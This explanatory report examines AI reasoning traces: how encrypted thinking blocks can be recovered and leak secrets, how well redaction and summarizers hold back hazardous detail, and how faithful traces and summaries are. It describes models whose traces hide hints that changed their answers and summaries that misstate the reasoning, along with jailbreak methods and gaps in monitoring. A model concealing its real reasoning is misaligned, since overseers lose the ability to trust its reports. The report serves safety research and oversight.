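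Software that removes secrets from a log searches for, for example, a particular password or any text in the format of an API key. It can't find these in an encrypted block because encryption has turned the text into a long string of apparently random characters, and the customer has no key to decrypt it.

A developer who knows that an encrypted block contains a password cannot remove only the password, because any change to the encrypted text would invalidate the authentication tag used to prevent forged reasoning. The developer can only keep the whole block or delete it.

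The visible summary is little help in deciding which blocks to delete, because it may leave out the password, and when reasoning is omitted there is no summary at all. It is safest to assume that any block could repeat anything the agent had seen by that point.

Anthropic similarly advises developers who remove a secret or personal data from an ongoing conversation to also remove every thinking block after the point where that information first appeared. Claude then continues without that reasoning. If a password appears early in a long session, the developer could therefore have to remove nearly all of the session's reasoning.

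### Remedies and their costs

Panfilov and colleagues propose several remedies, including the four below. Providers would have to implement the first three, but anyone who publishes a log can apply the fourth by stripping the blocks from it.

| Remedy | What it does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | Makes a block useless outside its original context | Breaks programs that edit history, switch models or move between accounts |
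| Key rotation | Makes old blocks permanently unreadable | Also cuts off legitimate old sessions |
| Server storage | Keeps the trace out of the customer's files | More storage and a more complicated service; conflicts with zero data retention |
| Stripping | Removes hidden data before a log is shared | Nobody can resume the session with its reasoning intact |

#### Binding

Account binding is the easiest change to implement. The provider adds an account identifier to the associated data and compares it with the account making the request. The server doesn't have to store a copy of the conversation, so the method works for stateless requests.

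Binding a block to its conversation is harder, because developers have good reasons to change a conversation. They branch it to try two approaches, or replace old turns with a short summary when it gets too long, which is known as compaction. If each block depended on every earlier word, these edits would invalidate it. Panfilov and colleagues suggest linking each block only to its account, its session and the block immediately before it. The provider would put a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from other data, into the new block's associated data:

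> hash(account, session, hash(previous reasoning, salt), another salt)

A salt is extra data that makes the inputs harder to guess. The researchers would combine this chain with a compact record on the server, so the server could still verify the order of the remaining blocks after a developer removed some. They acknowledge that the chain would make recovery harder but not impossible.

Anthropic chose a stricter check, which covers the standing instructions, the tools and every earlier message. A program now fails the check if it adds a temporary reminder to a conversation and later removes it, or if it does its own compaction and keeps recent reasoning. Anthropic says compaction is probably the most common reason developers need to change their code. It offers compaction that runs on Anthropic's servers, and a way to add or remove tools without editing earlier messages.

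Developers who can't adapt immediately can tell the API to drop the affected blocks. The request then succeeds, but the model may have to repeat some of its reasoning. Anthropic warns that this can significantly increase the number of output tokens, which the customer pays for. A person who switches accounts in the middle of a Claude Code session faces the same cost.

#### Key rotation

New binding rules can't change blocks already in public logs. To protect those, a provider would have to replace its old encryption keys and refuse every block made with them. A company that had paused a project would then lose that project's reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that providers accept both old and new blocks for a limited period and reissue a customer's old blocks after confirming who owns the session, but the old blocks in public logs would remain usable during that period.

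When Anthropic introduced account binding in September 2026, it said the rule did not affect blocks from earlier models, so it may not protect people who published Claude logs before then. They can remove the blocks from their own copies but not from copies others have downloaded, so it is safer to also replace any passwords or keys that were in the agent's context.

#### Server storage

If the provider stores the reasoning trace, the customer's log contains only an identifier and no encrypted reasoning to recover. OpenAI's stored responses already work this way. The provider must pay for storage and track every session, and its servers hold one more record of the customer's data. Organizations that require zero data retention can't accept that, and encrypted blocks exist partly to serve them, so server storage can replace the blocks for only some customers.

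A provider could also delete the reasoning after each turn instead of storing or returning it. That would remove the privacy risk from old blocks, but newer models would lose the continuity they get from keeping earlier reasoning.

#### Stripping blocks before sharing

A published log loses little when the encrypted blocks are removed, because readers can't decrypt them. However, anyone who continues the session from that log must do so without the model's earlier reasoning. This can matter for long research runs that are expensive to repeat, but the publisher can keep a complete private copy.

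Panfilov and colleagues recommend stripping all reasoning blocks whenever the agent had access to secret or private information. They also advise against keeping raw logs in shared workspaces or code repositories, even after someone has cleaned the visible text. The provider's systems must decrypt a block before the model can use it, so its contents are only as safe as those systems. The researchers advise users never to rely on encrypted reasoning to keep information confidential.

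## Do redaction and summarizing keep hazardous detail from the reader?

Redaction and summarizing can both keep hazardous detail from the reader, but OpenAI and Anthropic have published few figures on how often they do. Redaction works only if a classifier recognizes the dangerous passage in time, and summarizing only if a second model leaves the passage out of its summary. In one published result, an OpenAI summarizer scored 0.95 on a safety test, so about one output in twenty was unsafe.

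### How redaction worked in Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Before releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic tested it with malicious prompts and dual-use ones, which have both legitimate and dangerous purposes. Testers looked for harmful text in the thinking block, the final answer, and any reasoning that a jailbreak had drawn out elsewhere. The redaction classifier covered only the thinking block, and Anthropic used other classifiers to monitor prompts and outputs for harmful use.

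Anthropic wanted the system to encrypt passages rarely, and only where the potential for harm was high. Its description of the classifier doesn't give the confidence threshold for encrypting a passage.

The system card prints two versions of the response to the request for cookie-stealing code described earlier, one with encryption and one without. The traces are identical up to the line that introduces the code. The encrypted version stops partway through that line, so the reader doesn't see the code or the rest of the trace. The reader can still see a short explanation of the attack and the model's decision to provide an example. The printed opening of the answer is the same in both versions.

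In this example, the text is cut off before any code appears. A classifier that had to process some code to detect it would have let the first lines through, unless the server briefly delayed sending the text. Anthropic does not explain how the system stopped so early.

The developer received the flagged passage as a separate block of type `redacted_thinking`, with the encrypted text in its `data` field. According to AWS, the block could contain some or all of the trace. AWS suggested that applications show users a short notice that some reasoning had been encrypted for safety. It also published a test prompt that triggers a redacted block, so that developers could check their software without writing a dangerous request.

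The model could still use the hidden passage because only the customer's copy was encrypted, and the server decrypted that copy if the developer's program sent it back. A model explaining how to defend a website could therefore work through an attack in its trace and use the result.

This also means redaction could not stop the hidden code from reappearing in the answer. Only the model's safety training and Anthropic's other safeguards could.

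### What replaced it in Claude 4

Starting with Claude 4, customers received the whole trace in encrypted form, along with a readable summary. Customers can't read any of the encrypted copy, so no classifier has to find the dangerous part of the trace, but the summary could still reveal hazardous detail.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the summarizer processed only about the longest 5% of traces at launch. It would not have processed a short trace containing dangerous instructions, so a different safeguard would have had to keep those instructions from the reader.

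Redaction may have remained in use to keep hazardous detail from the reader. Anthropic's August 2025 developer guide covered Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three Claude 4 models, and it described redacted blocks without limiting them to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This fits the November 2026 guide better than AWS's statement that Claude 4 models do not produce such blocks.

When Anthropic says that summaries prevent misuse, it may mean that they stop people from following dangerous instructions, from distilling the model, or both. If it mainly means distillation, it may not have designed the summarizer to remove hazardous detail.

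Summaries on Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models have more detailed opening lines, which could let hazardous detail through. In the bicycle example, the bolt cutters appear in the second sentence of the trace, in the part such a summary would condense least. Anthropic does not say whether it checks the opening lines for hazards.

The newest Claude models return no reasoning text by default, so the reader sees no hazardous detail from the trace unless the developer asks for a summary.

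### Cutting a passage and rewriting it

The main decision in redaction is where to stop showing the trace. The reader sees the reasoning model's own words up to that point and nothing after it. A summarizer writes new text about the whole trace, so it has to choose what to mention and how specific to be about each point.

The table applies both devices to the bicycle trace, treating the bolt cutters as the hazardous detail. The outputs are invented.

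| Treatment | What the reader sees | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | "The user wants the lock off." A notice follows that the rest is not available. | Hides the bolt cutters, but also the worry about theft and the choice of a locksmith |
| A summary that filters | "Considered how to open the lock and whether the user owns the bicycle, then chose to suggest a locksmith." | Hides the bolt cutters and keeps the rest |
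| A summary that leaks | "Noted that bolt cutters would cut the cable in seconds, but suggested a locksmith in case the bicycle is not the user's." | Gives the reader the method |

Both summaries are accurate, but the one that reveals the hazardous detail is arguably the better account of the reasoning, because it includes the option the model rejected. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas of the trace, and in a hazardous trace the dangerous method may be one of them. A summarizer will therefore sometimes have to choose between reporting the reasoning well and hiding its dangerous parts.

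Redaction also leaves a visible marker, whereas a summary doesn't show whether the summarizer removed a hazard.

### The rate that matters

A summarizer has a hazard to filter only when the trace contains one. If the answer is hazardous too, hiding the trace does little good, because the reader already has the dangerous detail. The cases that test the filter are therefore those with a hazardous trace and a safe answer. The leak rate is the share of those cases in which the summary is hazardous:

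> leak rate = (hazardous trace, safe answer, hazardous summary) ÷ (hazardous trace, safe answer)

In 2026, Panfilov and colleagues recovered a reasoning trace that the provider had hidden. It contained harmful detail, although the model's visible answer had safely refused the request. This case does not show how well a summary would have filtered out that detail.

A provider could instead report leaks as a share of all responses, which makes almost any summarizer look good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider checks 100,000 responses and finds 60, or 0.06%, in which the answer is safe but the summary is hazardous. If only 1,000 of the responses had a hazardous trace and a safe answer, the summarizer's leak rate is 60 out of 1,000, or 6%.

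The same 60 leaks can describe very different summarizers:

| Responses checked | Hazardous trace, safe answer | Leaks | Share of all responses | Leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 60 | 0.06% | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 60 | 0.06% | 6% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 60 | 0.06% | 60% |

In the last row, the summarizer fails more than half the time, but the share of all responses is as low as in the first row.

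The overall share is still useful for judging the total harm, because it estimates how many leaks customers will encounter in normal use. The leak rate is a better guide to what happens when someone deliberately sends requests that produce hazardous traces, because that person's traces will be hazardous far more often than the average customer's.

The number of hazardous cases also limits the result's precision. With 60 leaks in 1,000 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4.5% to 7.5%. Finding no leaks in 100 cases is still compatible with a true leak rate of about 3%.

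The same calculation works for redaction. The numerator is the number of cases in which dangerous text reached the reader because the classifier missed it or the cut came too late. A provider could use the two rates to compare redaction with summarizing on the same traces.

### OpenAI's summarizer tests

OpenAI included a summarizer evaluation in the system card for o1, its first reasoning model, and also tested the summarizers for later models. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) covers a ChatGPT feature that searches the web in many steps and writes a report. Unlike OpenAI's developer guide, the card identifies the summarizer as o3-mini, a small reasoning model given custom instructions.

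OpenAI says it tested this summarizer with its standard safety evaluations, including one for disallowed content. The disallowed content results include scores for the deep research model and several others, but not for the summarizer. OpenAI's list of measures against disallowed content includes further training, a blocklist, output classifiers, output filters and abuse monitoring, but not summarizing, so OpenAI may not have counted it as a safeguard.

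The same card has scores for o3-mini as an ordinary chat model. It scored 0.91 on a difficult set of requests for disallowed content and 0.24 on a set of conversations that OpenAI had selected because o3-mini had failed on them. Neither score measures the summarizer, which had different instructions and a different task.

#### The score of 0.95

OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* reports that the summarizer for both models scored 0.95 on `not_unsafe`, the share of outputs that did not break OpenAI's content policies. The score comes from OpenAI's standard refusal evaluation, a set of requests for content that the policies forbid, such as hateful text or instructions for illegal acts. An automated grader decided whether each output broke the policies.

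The models' own answers did better. Across 13 categories of forbidden content, o3 scored between 0.98 and 1. The smaller o4-mini scored at least 0.96 in every category except extremist propaganda, where it scored 0.93. OpenAI notes that this category had only 30 prompts and that o4-mini correctly refused 28 of them.

OpenAI reports the summarizer's result in one sentence, without a breakdown by category or the number of prompts. It is also unclear from that sentence whether the summarizer was tested as a filter, by summarizing traces that o3 and o4-mini wrote in response to the test prompts, or answered the prompts directly.

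If OpenAI did test summaries of o3's traces, on the same prompts as o3's answers, then at least about 3% of the prompts produced an unsafe summary with a safe answer. About 5% of the summaries would have been unsafe, compared with at most about 2% of the answers, so the gap would be at least 3% even if every unsafe answer came with an unsafe summary.

This still doesn't give the leak rate, because OpenAI does not report how many of the traces were hazardous. If 10% of the prompts produced a hazardous trace and a safe answer, a minimum of 3% of all prompts would mean a leak rate of at least 30%. If 50% did, the leak rate would be at least 6%. Both examples assume that the summarizer added no hazards of its own. They illustrate how much the leak rate depends on the missing number and are not estimates of how o3's summarizer performed.

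#### Why the score could be too harsh or too kind

Automated graders sometimes count harmless text as unsafe. In the April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI investigated a score of 0.868 for hate speech and traced it to translation requests that contained disallowed content but did not violate its policies. A grader might also count a summary as unsafe because it restates a user's hateful request in order to explain a refusal, so some of the summarizer's 5% may have been harmless.

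However, the test was easy. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the standard evaluation as relatively saturated, meaning that recent models score too close to perfect for it to reveal small changes in safety, and OpenAI planned to stop publishing it. On the harder set in the o3 card, the models' answers scored lower, at 0.92 for o3 and 0.90 for o4-mini, and OpenAI reported no summarizer score alongside them. A summarizer that scored 0.95 on the easy set would probably do worse on the hard one because it would be summarizing more dangerous traces.

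OpenAI also tested GPT-5 on a harder set of long, realistic conversations that it had first used for an earlier product, ChatGPT agent. In discussing the results, OpenAI compares the new models with older ones and does not mention a summarizer.

### What Anthropic's tests measured

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with tens of thousands of prompts each, including simple requests that clearly broke its rules. With reasoning switched on, an automatic grader judged 98.94% of Opus 4's responses and 99.40% of Sonnet 4's to be harmless, compared with 99.65% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic found that the remaining failures mostly happened because the model missed a subtle harmful intention.

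Anthropic also released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than Sonnet 4, aimed particularly at biological weapons. These safeguards blocked every harmful response when Anthropic repeated the biology prompts, raising Opus 4's overall rate of harmless responses with reasoning on to 99.13%.

These results give each response one grade, without separate grades for the trace, the summary and the answer. If the summary leaked a method but the answer refused, the response could be graded a failure or the leak could go unnoticed, depending on which text the grader read. The results therefore provide little evidence about the summarizer.

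Anthropic's earlier testing of Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closer to measuring a leak rate, because it judged the thinking block and the final answer separately. To measure a summarizer, Anthropic would also have to judge the summary and count the cases in which the thinking block was hazardous and the answer safe. Google's guide doesn't give an error rate either, so customers can't compare the three providers' leak rates.

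To measure the leak rate, a provider would have to choose its prompts carefully. OpenAI already estimates how often its newer models produce disallowed content, using a sample that resembles real traffic, with identifying details removed. Such a sample reflects normal use, but hazardous traces may be so rare in it that the provider would have to check an enormous number of responses. Prompts written to be harmful would produce hazardous traces much more often, but their mix of subjects would differ from real use. Many of the answers might also be hazardous, which would exclude those cases from the calculation.

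### Hard cases

Measuring the leak rate depends on a grader being able to classify every trace, summary and answer as hazardous or safe. Some text is hard to classify, and redaction and summarizing handle it differently.

#### A method named without its steps

A summary may name a dangerous method without explaining how to carry it out. For example, it might mention that the model considered attacking a company through an outdated login page and then refused to help, but include no code or instructions.

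When training GPT-5, OpenAI treated many requests in biology and computer security as safe to answer in general terms but potentially dangerous to answer in enough detail to act on. By that standard, a summary that only names the login page would usually be safe.

Naming the weak point helps some readers more than others. A beginner who learns that it is the login page still has to learn how to attack it, but an experienced attacker may already know how and lack only the right target. For such an attacker, the name is the most valuable part of the trace, and the short summary still includes it.

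The measured leak rate can depend heavily on what counts as a leak. Suppose that, of 1,000 summaries of hazardous traces with safe answers, 60 repeat usable steps and another 200 only name the method. The leak rate is 6% if the grader counts only usable steps and 26% if it also counts naming the method. If a provider published both figures, readers could apply their own standard.

Redaction can similarly leave hazardous detail in the text that remains visible. In Anthropic's example, the visible part of the trace names the attack and explains in general terms how it works, while the code is hidden. This is suitable for a well-known attack on websites, which anyone can look up by name, but it would work poorly if the name itself were the secret.

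#### Harmless passages redacted by mistake

A nurse asking about overdoses or a programmer fixing a security hole may get a trace that resembles a dangerous one. If the classifier flags it, the reader can lose everything after the flagged point, including harmless reasoning.

Anthropic's account of its redaction classifier includes neither a detection rate nor a false positive rate. The same system card includes both for Anthropic's defenses against prompt injection, in which attackers hide text on a web page or elsewhere to trick the model into harmful actions. In a test, those defenses stopped 88% of attacks, with a false positive rate of 0.5%.

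When hazardous traces are rare, even an accurate classifier can flag many harmless ones. In another invented set of 100,000 responses, 1,000 have hazardous traces. A classifier that flags 90% of the hazardous traces and 1% of the 99,000 harmless ones would flag 900 hazardous traces and 990 harmless ones. If every flagged trace were redacted, more than half of the redacted traces would be harmless.

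The provider can make the classifier less sensitive, which reduces these mistakes but lets more hazardous passages through. Anthropic aimed to redact rarely, and only where the potential for harm was high, which suggests that it preferred showing a few borderline passages to hiding many harmless ones. It also had to adjust this balance in the biology safeguards of Claude Fable 5, which had been switching users to a less capable model after ordinary biology questions. It later announced changes that substantially reduced these false positives.

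Summarizers can make the same mistake by leaving out harmless technical detail that resembles something dangerous. Nobody outside the company would notice, because the summary would still read smoothly. OpenAI measures the equivalent problem in its models' answers, and o3 complied with 84% of the harmless but sensitive-sounding requests in the company's standard evaluation. OpenAI reports no such figure for the summarizer.

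#### Dangerous detail spread over many harmless sentences

A trace about the security of an office building might include three details in separate sentences: when the guards change shifts, that a side door has no camera, and that the alarm takes a minute to sound. Each detail is unremarkable alone, but together they amount to a plan for a burglary.

A classifier that checked each sentence separately would miss the plan. One that processed the whole trace so far might detect it at the third detail, but a streaming application would already have shown the reader the first two. The server could prevent this by holding the entire trace until the model had finished, but the reader would then lose the live display. Anthropic does not say how much of the preceding text its classifier processed.

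A summarizer could do better or worse. It might reduce all three sentences to "reviewed the building's security", which reveals no hazardous detail. But summarizers are meant to condense scattered points, so it might instead write that the side door is unwatched during the shift change. That sentence is more useful to a burglar than several pages of raw reasoning, because it puts the plan together. A test that only checked whether the summary repeated a dangerous passage from the trace would miss this, because no single passage in the trace contains the plan.

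The same difficulty arises across a conversation. One of the jailbreaks Anthropic used on Claude 3.7 Sonnet was gradualism, a series of prompts that starts out harmless and slowly becomes harmful. Someone using this method could collect one detail from each of several summaries, all of which would pass if graded separately. To catch this, the grader would have to read all the summaries in a conversation together.

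## How faithful summaries are to the reasoning behind them

A summary can mislead readers in two ways. The model's raw trace may leave out what led to its answer (poor trace faithfulness), or the summarizer may misreport a faithful trace (poor summary faithfulness). Researchers have often studied the first problem, using models whose traces anyone can read. There is much less evidence on the second, because people outside the provider can rarely compare a commercial summary with its trace. The best evidence so far is a set of 33 comparisons published in August 2026.

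### Two separate gaps

Either kind of faithfulness can fail while the other holds. Suppose someone asks a model which planet has the shortest day. The model normally answers Jupiter, which is correct, but it switches to Saturn when the question comes with a note that a professor favors Saturn. The table gives two invented examples of traces the model might write.

| Raw trace | Summary | Where the note disappears |
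|---|---|---|
| "Saturn is a gas giant and turns once in under eleven hours. Saturn." | "Considered how fast the planets turn and chose Saturn." | Between the computation and the trace |
| "Jupiter takes just under ten hours and Saturn over ten and a half. But the professor says Saturn, so I'll go with that." | "Considered how fast the planets turn and chose Saturn." | Between the trace and the summary |

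The customer receives the same sentence in both cases. In the first row, the summary accurately reflects the trace, so a customer who obtained the trace would learn nothing more about the professor. In the second row, the trace gives the real reason, and the error comes only from the summarizer.

### Omission, distortion and tidying

The summary in the second row has a fault of omission because it leaves out something in the trace that would change the reader's idea of how the model reached its answer. Every summary leaves things out, and omissions that wouldn't change that idea don't count as faults.

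Distortion means the summary contains something the trace does not support. A summarizer might state a guess as a fact, or present an idea the model rejected as one it used.

A summarizer can tidy a confused trace into an orderly account. For example, it might summarize three failed attempts and a lucky guess as "Tried several approaches and found the answer." This is defensible, but it gives the reader more confidence in the answer than the trace would. Tidying is hard to separate from good summarizing because people want a summary to be easier to follow than the original.

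### The 2026 comparison

Panfilov and colleagues compared summaries with hidden traces they had recovered in their security research, using problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics exam. They kept one trace per problem and only used traces whose length was within 5% of the token count the provider reported. This left 18 traces from Claude Opus 4.8 and 15 from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A language-model judge and Claude Code flagged likely mismatches, and the researchers then inspected all 33 pairs themselves.

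On Codeforces programming contest problems, the hidden reasoning of Claude models was about five times as long as the summaries. This ratio does not measure faithfulness. It also varies a lot, and in one of the AIME pairs the summary repeats nearly the whole calculation.

#### The pentagon problem

The researchers' main example is a geometry problem about a pentagon ABCDE with sides AB = 14, BC = 7, CD = 24, DE = 13 and EA = 26, and angles of 60° at B and E. The task is to find the smallest total distance from a point X to the five corners. That minimum has the form m + n√p, and the answer to submit is m + n + p.

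One way to solve it is to split the distances into two groups. The distances from X to B and E add up to at least the length of BE, which is 38. The distances to A, C and D add up to at least 19√3. A single point achieves both minimums, so the smallest total is 38 + 19√3, and the answer is 38 + 19 + 3 = 60.

Opus 4.8 began its trace with "This is a known AIME problem. Answer 60." It then calculated two diagonals, AC = 7√3 and AD = 13√3, and checked triangle ACD for a right angle, which it did not have. After that it alternated between calculating and trying to remember. It got as far as "Answer is 38 +" and wrongly attributed the problem to the 2019 exam.

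The summary opens with "I'm working through this pentagon problem using the law of cosines." It gives the same two diagonals, identifies ABC and AED as right triangles, describes a pattern in the side lengths and moves on to coordinates. The mathematics is correct, but the opening leaves out the answer the model remembered and its attempts to recall the rest. Someone with only the summary would think the model noticed a useful structure and followed it, whereas in the trace the model starts with an answer and then looks for a way to reach it.

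Panfilov and colleagues print only the beginning of each text, so the summary may have given the answer further on.

#### How many summaries hid an early answer

The pentagon was one of several cases of recall. In 9 of the 18 Opus traces, the model stated the answer before deriving it. Most of the summaries of these traces showed this. The researchers' appendix counts eight summaries that also gave the answer first.

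According to the appendix, the ninth case is a problem about a circle of radius 6 inside a circle of radius 15. Yet the printed summary for that problem opens with "The answer is 293", exactly as the trace does. The two differ in the next sentence, where the model wrote "Let me verify by computing" and the summary has "Let me set up coordinates". The summary still shows that the answer came first, but it omits the explicit statement that the calculation was a check.

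The pentagon problem doesn't fit this count well, because the printed part of its summary contains no early answer. It may have been outside the sample of 18, perhaps because its recovered trace failed the length check. Or it may be the real ninth case, with the circle problem among the other eight. Either way, at least eight of the nine summaries disclosed the early answer.

In the appendix, the summaries reveal a remembered answer in eight of nine cases, which weakens one of the paper's claims. In the main text, Panfilov and colleagues report a "considerable number" of unfaithful summaries and use the pentagon to illustrate them, which could easily lead a reader to conclude that summaries usually hide a remembered answer. Nine cases are also too few for a precise rate, and the 95% confidence interval for disclosure runs from about 52% to nearly 100%.

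#### A lost question mark and a missing calculation

Two other pairs have clearer faults. One problem asks for the area of the region of a plane that satisfies a set of inequalities. The area has the form a√b, and the answer is a + b. Opus 4.8 started with the answer, 510, then tried to remember the area and wrote 225√3/2 with a question mark. It abandoned that value and calculated the correct one, 507√3. The summary gives the abandoned value as the region's area, without the question mark, and two sentences later gives 507√3. This is distortion, because the summary states a guess as fact. An attentive reader would notice that the two areas conflict but could not tell which one was a guess.

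This summary does mention that the model was verifying an answer, a detail that is missing from the circle summary. The same summarizer is evidently inconsistent about keeping such cues.

The other pair comes from GPT-5.6 Sol. The problem divides the letters A to L at random into six pairs and asks for the probability that the alphabetically last pair contains G. The model counted 1,920 favorable arrangements out of 10,395, reduced the fraction to 128/693 and added the numerator and denominator to get 821. It ended its trace with a few remarks on how to present the solution, and the summary covers only those remarks. The summary appears under the heading "Formulating steps" and contains praise for the user's request for a step-by-step approach, but no mathematics.

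The summary also includes a plan to focus on "unique words first", which seems to be a misreading of the model's shorthand for a step in its proof. The model had noted that the pairs all begin with different letters, so comparing first letters is enough to put them in order.

Panfilov and colleagues suggest that faults like these are to be expected when a weaker model summarizes a stronger one. The shorthand in the traces probably makes summarizing harder. They found compressed, repetitive language in many recovered GPT traces, and more often than in those of Claude or Gemini. In one session, GPT-5 was trying to work out why an operating system would not display its text. Its trace includes "Ok I'm stuck" and the phrase "marinade gloom", scattered among valid calculations of memory addresses. A fluent summary of that session would hide how badly the reasoning had broken down. However, the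 researchers do not print the summary, so the letter problem is their only direct example of a fluent summary of a barely readable trace.

#### How far the results reach

The appendix describes three flawed summaries among the 33, or 9%, and the pentagon case may be a fourth. The researchers present these as examples and give no total for either model, so the number in the sample could be higher. They also do not report how many of GPT-5.6 Sol's traces began with the answer.

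The exam probably inflated the number of early answers. The problems and their solutions had been online since early 2025, and Opus 4.8 explicitly recognized the pentagon problem as a known one. When a customer asks about a new contract or a fault in private software, there is no published answer for the model to recall. Early answers might be rarer in those cases, but a summarizer could still leave out a hedge or most of the work.

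A length within 5% is good evidence that a recovered trace is nearly complete, but it cannot confirm the exact wording. The missing calculation in the letter problem is too large to be a recovery error. The difference between "verify by computing" and "set up coordinates" is only a few words, so it deserves less weight.

The comparison shows that commercial summaries sometimes omit or distort important parts of a trace, but not how often this happens. Its sample contains only mathematics.

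### Influences that never reach the trace

The pentagon trace was candid about its remembered answer. Many traces are less open about what influenced the model.

The best-known evidence is an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2025, using a method similar to the clue test in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card. Researchers used six kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion, an answer hidden in the file's metadata and an answer key that the model was not supposed to have. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces acknowledged 25% of the hints that changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1's acknowledged 39%.

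Traces that omitted the model's use of the hint were longer on average than those that disclosed it, so length does not indicate honesty. Anthropic's researchers also studied training that rewarded models for using hints. The models used the hints more often but mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

Both of those models are now old, but Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models from nine families, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. Across 41,832 runs, the share of traces that acknowledged a hint that had influenced the answer ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this share better than its size did.

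How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They acknowledged only 35.5% of hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer and 53.9% of those that appealed to a professor's opinion. Young also cites an experiment on 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

All 12 models did better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet had in 2025, but part of the difference may come from the scoring. When Young applied three scoring methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by as much as 12.9 percentage points. The range across models is much wider, so trace faithfulness does vary by model, but small differences between two studies could come from scoring alone.

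#### What disappears between the trace and the answer

In a companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint and searched the traces and the final answers separately for words related to the hint.

| Where the hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Neither | 11.8% |
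| Answer only | 0.5% |

About two thirds of the answers didn't mention the hint, though most of the traces behind them did. The gap was very large for gpt-oss-120b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models. None of its 819 answers included any of the words, but 93% of its traces did. At the low end was Qwen3.5-27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, for which the words appeared only in the trace in 19.6% of cases.

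Word searches are a rough method. They miss paraphrases, and some search terms, such as "source" and "pattern", can appear in a trace for other reasons, so a match does not always mean that the model understood the hint's effect on it. But both texts were searched in the same way, and the difference between the results is large.

Young did not test summaries, but the result matters for them because it shows how much can depend on which text the reader gets. A summarizer that kept every mention of a hint would reveal most of the hidden cases. If it left out the hint as a minor detail, the customer would learn little more than from the answer alone.

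### Summaries as research data

Many researchers want to study the reasoning of the leading commercial models, and a summary is often all they can get. If they treat the summary as the trace, their results combine the behavior of two models. For a hint experiment, and assuming that the summarizer never invents a disclosure, the relationship is:

> disclosure rate in summaries = disclosure rate in traces × share of disclosures that the summarizer keeps

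If 90% of a model's traces disclose the hint and the summarizer keeps half of those disclosures, the researcher finds disclosure in 45% of the summaries. The researcher finds the same rate if only 50% of the traces disclose the hint and the summarizer keeps 90% of those disclosures. A researcher who sees only the summaries therefore can't tell which of the two models discloses the hint more often in its traces.

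Providers publish no version numbers for their summarizers, so a researcher who repeated the experiment later could also mistake a change in the summarizer for a change in the model.

*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, October 2026) shows how this affects real results. Models had to decide whether a statement followed from a program written in Prolog, a programming language made of facts and rules. For each statement that did follow, the researchers made a matching version where it did not, by altering one necessary fact. A model that reasoned correctly about the altered version should have identified the missing fact.

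On the hardest problems, which needed chains of 22 steps, GPT-5.5 correctly recognized 84 statements as unprovable. The researchers had only summaries of its reasoning, which they used GPT-5.5 to classify. They checked a tenth of the problems by hand.

| Content of GPT-5.5's summary | Cases |
|---|---|
| Cited the missing fact | 34 |
| Blamed a different fact, which was in fact provable | 21 |
| Gave a vague or incomplete proof | 15 |
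| Contained no reasoning, only the answer | 14 |

Al-Negheimish and colleagues concluded that the reasoning was not faithful to the actual derivation. But summarizing could easily produce the results in the last two rows. A vague proof may be a condensed version of an exact one, and OpenAI's summaries are sometimes empty even after long reasoning. If all 29 of those traces had cited the missing fact, the total would be 63 of 84, or 75%, instead of 40%. The study cannot show where in that range the true figure lies.

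Wrong facts are harder to attribute to the summarizer, though it could still be the source. The model might have suspected that something was true, checked it and moved on, and the summary might have kept only the suspicion. The lost question mark in the AIME comparison was an error of this type.

The researchers also tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose full trace they could read. It correctly recognized 91 unprovable statements, but only 11% of those traces mentioned the missing fact. This is much better evidence that a model can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, since no summarizer was involved. Comparing this 11% with GPT-5.5's 40% doesn't show that GPT-5.5 reasons more faithfully, because the GPT-5.5 figure comes from summaries rather than full traces.

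The word "faithful" is also difficult to apply here. If a model is wrong about which fact is missing and writes what it believes in its trace, it has made a logical mistake, but the trace records that mistake faithfully. The Prolog test measures whether the stated reason is correct, whereas the hint experiments measure whether it is the reason that led to the model's answer.

Al-Negheimish and colleagues list their lack of access to the real traces as a limitation of their study. Researchers without this access can count empty summaries separately and describe their results as findings about summaries. They can also repeat the test on an open-weight model, first with its full traces and then with summaries of those traces written by another model. The drop between the two results would roughly show how much a summarizer removes, although the providers' own summarizers may behave differently.

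Some outside testers avoid the problem by reading the traces themselves. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it let Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, read the model's chain of thought for two days. Apollo compared Astra with GPT-5.5 instead of the newer GPT-5.6 Sol because it had no access to Sol's chain of thought.

### GPT-6 Astra and reasoning outside the text

Astra can do more than earlier OpenAI models without writing its reasoning down, a problem that better summarizing cannot fix. Two days before OpenAI released it on September 3, 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had built part of it with a technique called recurrent depth, or looping.

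All language models do some computing that never becomes text. A model generates each token by passing data through a series of layers. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that the number of steps in one pass limits how far the model can get, so a reasoning model writes down an intermediate result and uses it as input for the next pass. These written results make up the raw trace. A looped model passes data through some of the same layers several times before it writes anything. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...*, describes each extra pass as reasoning that leaves no text behind.

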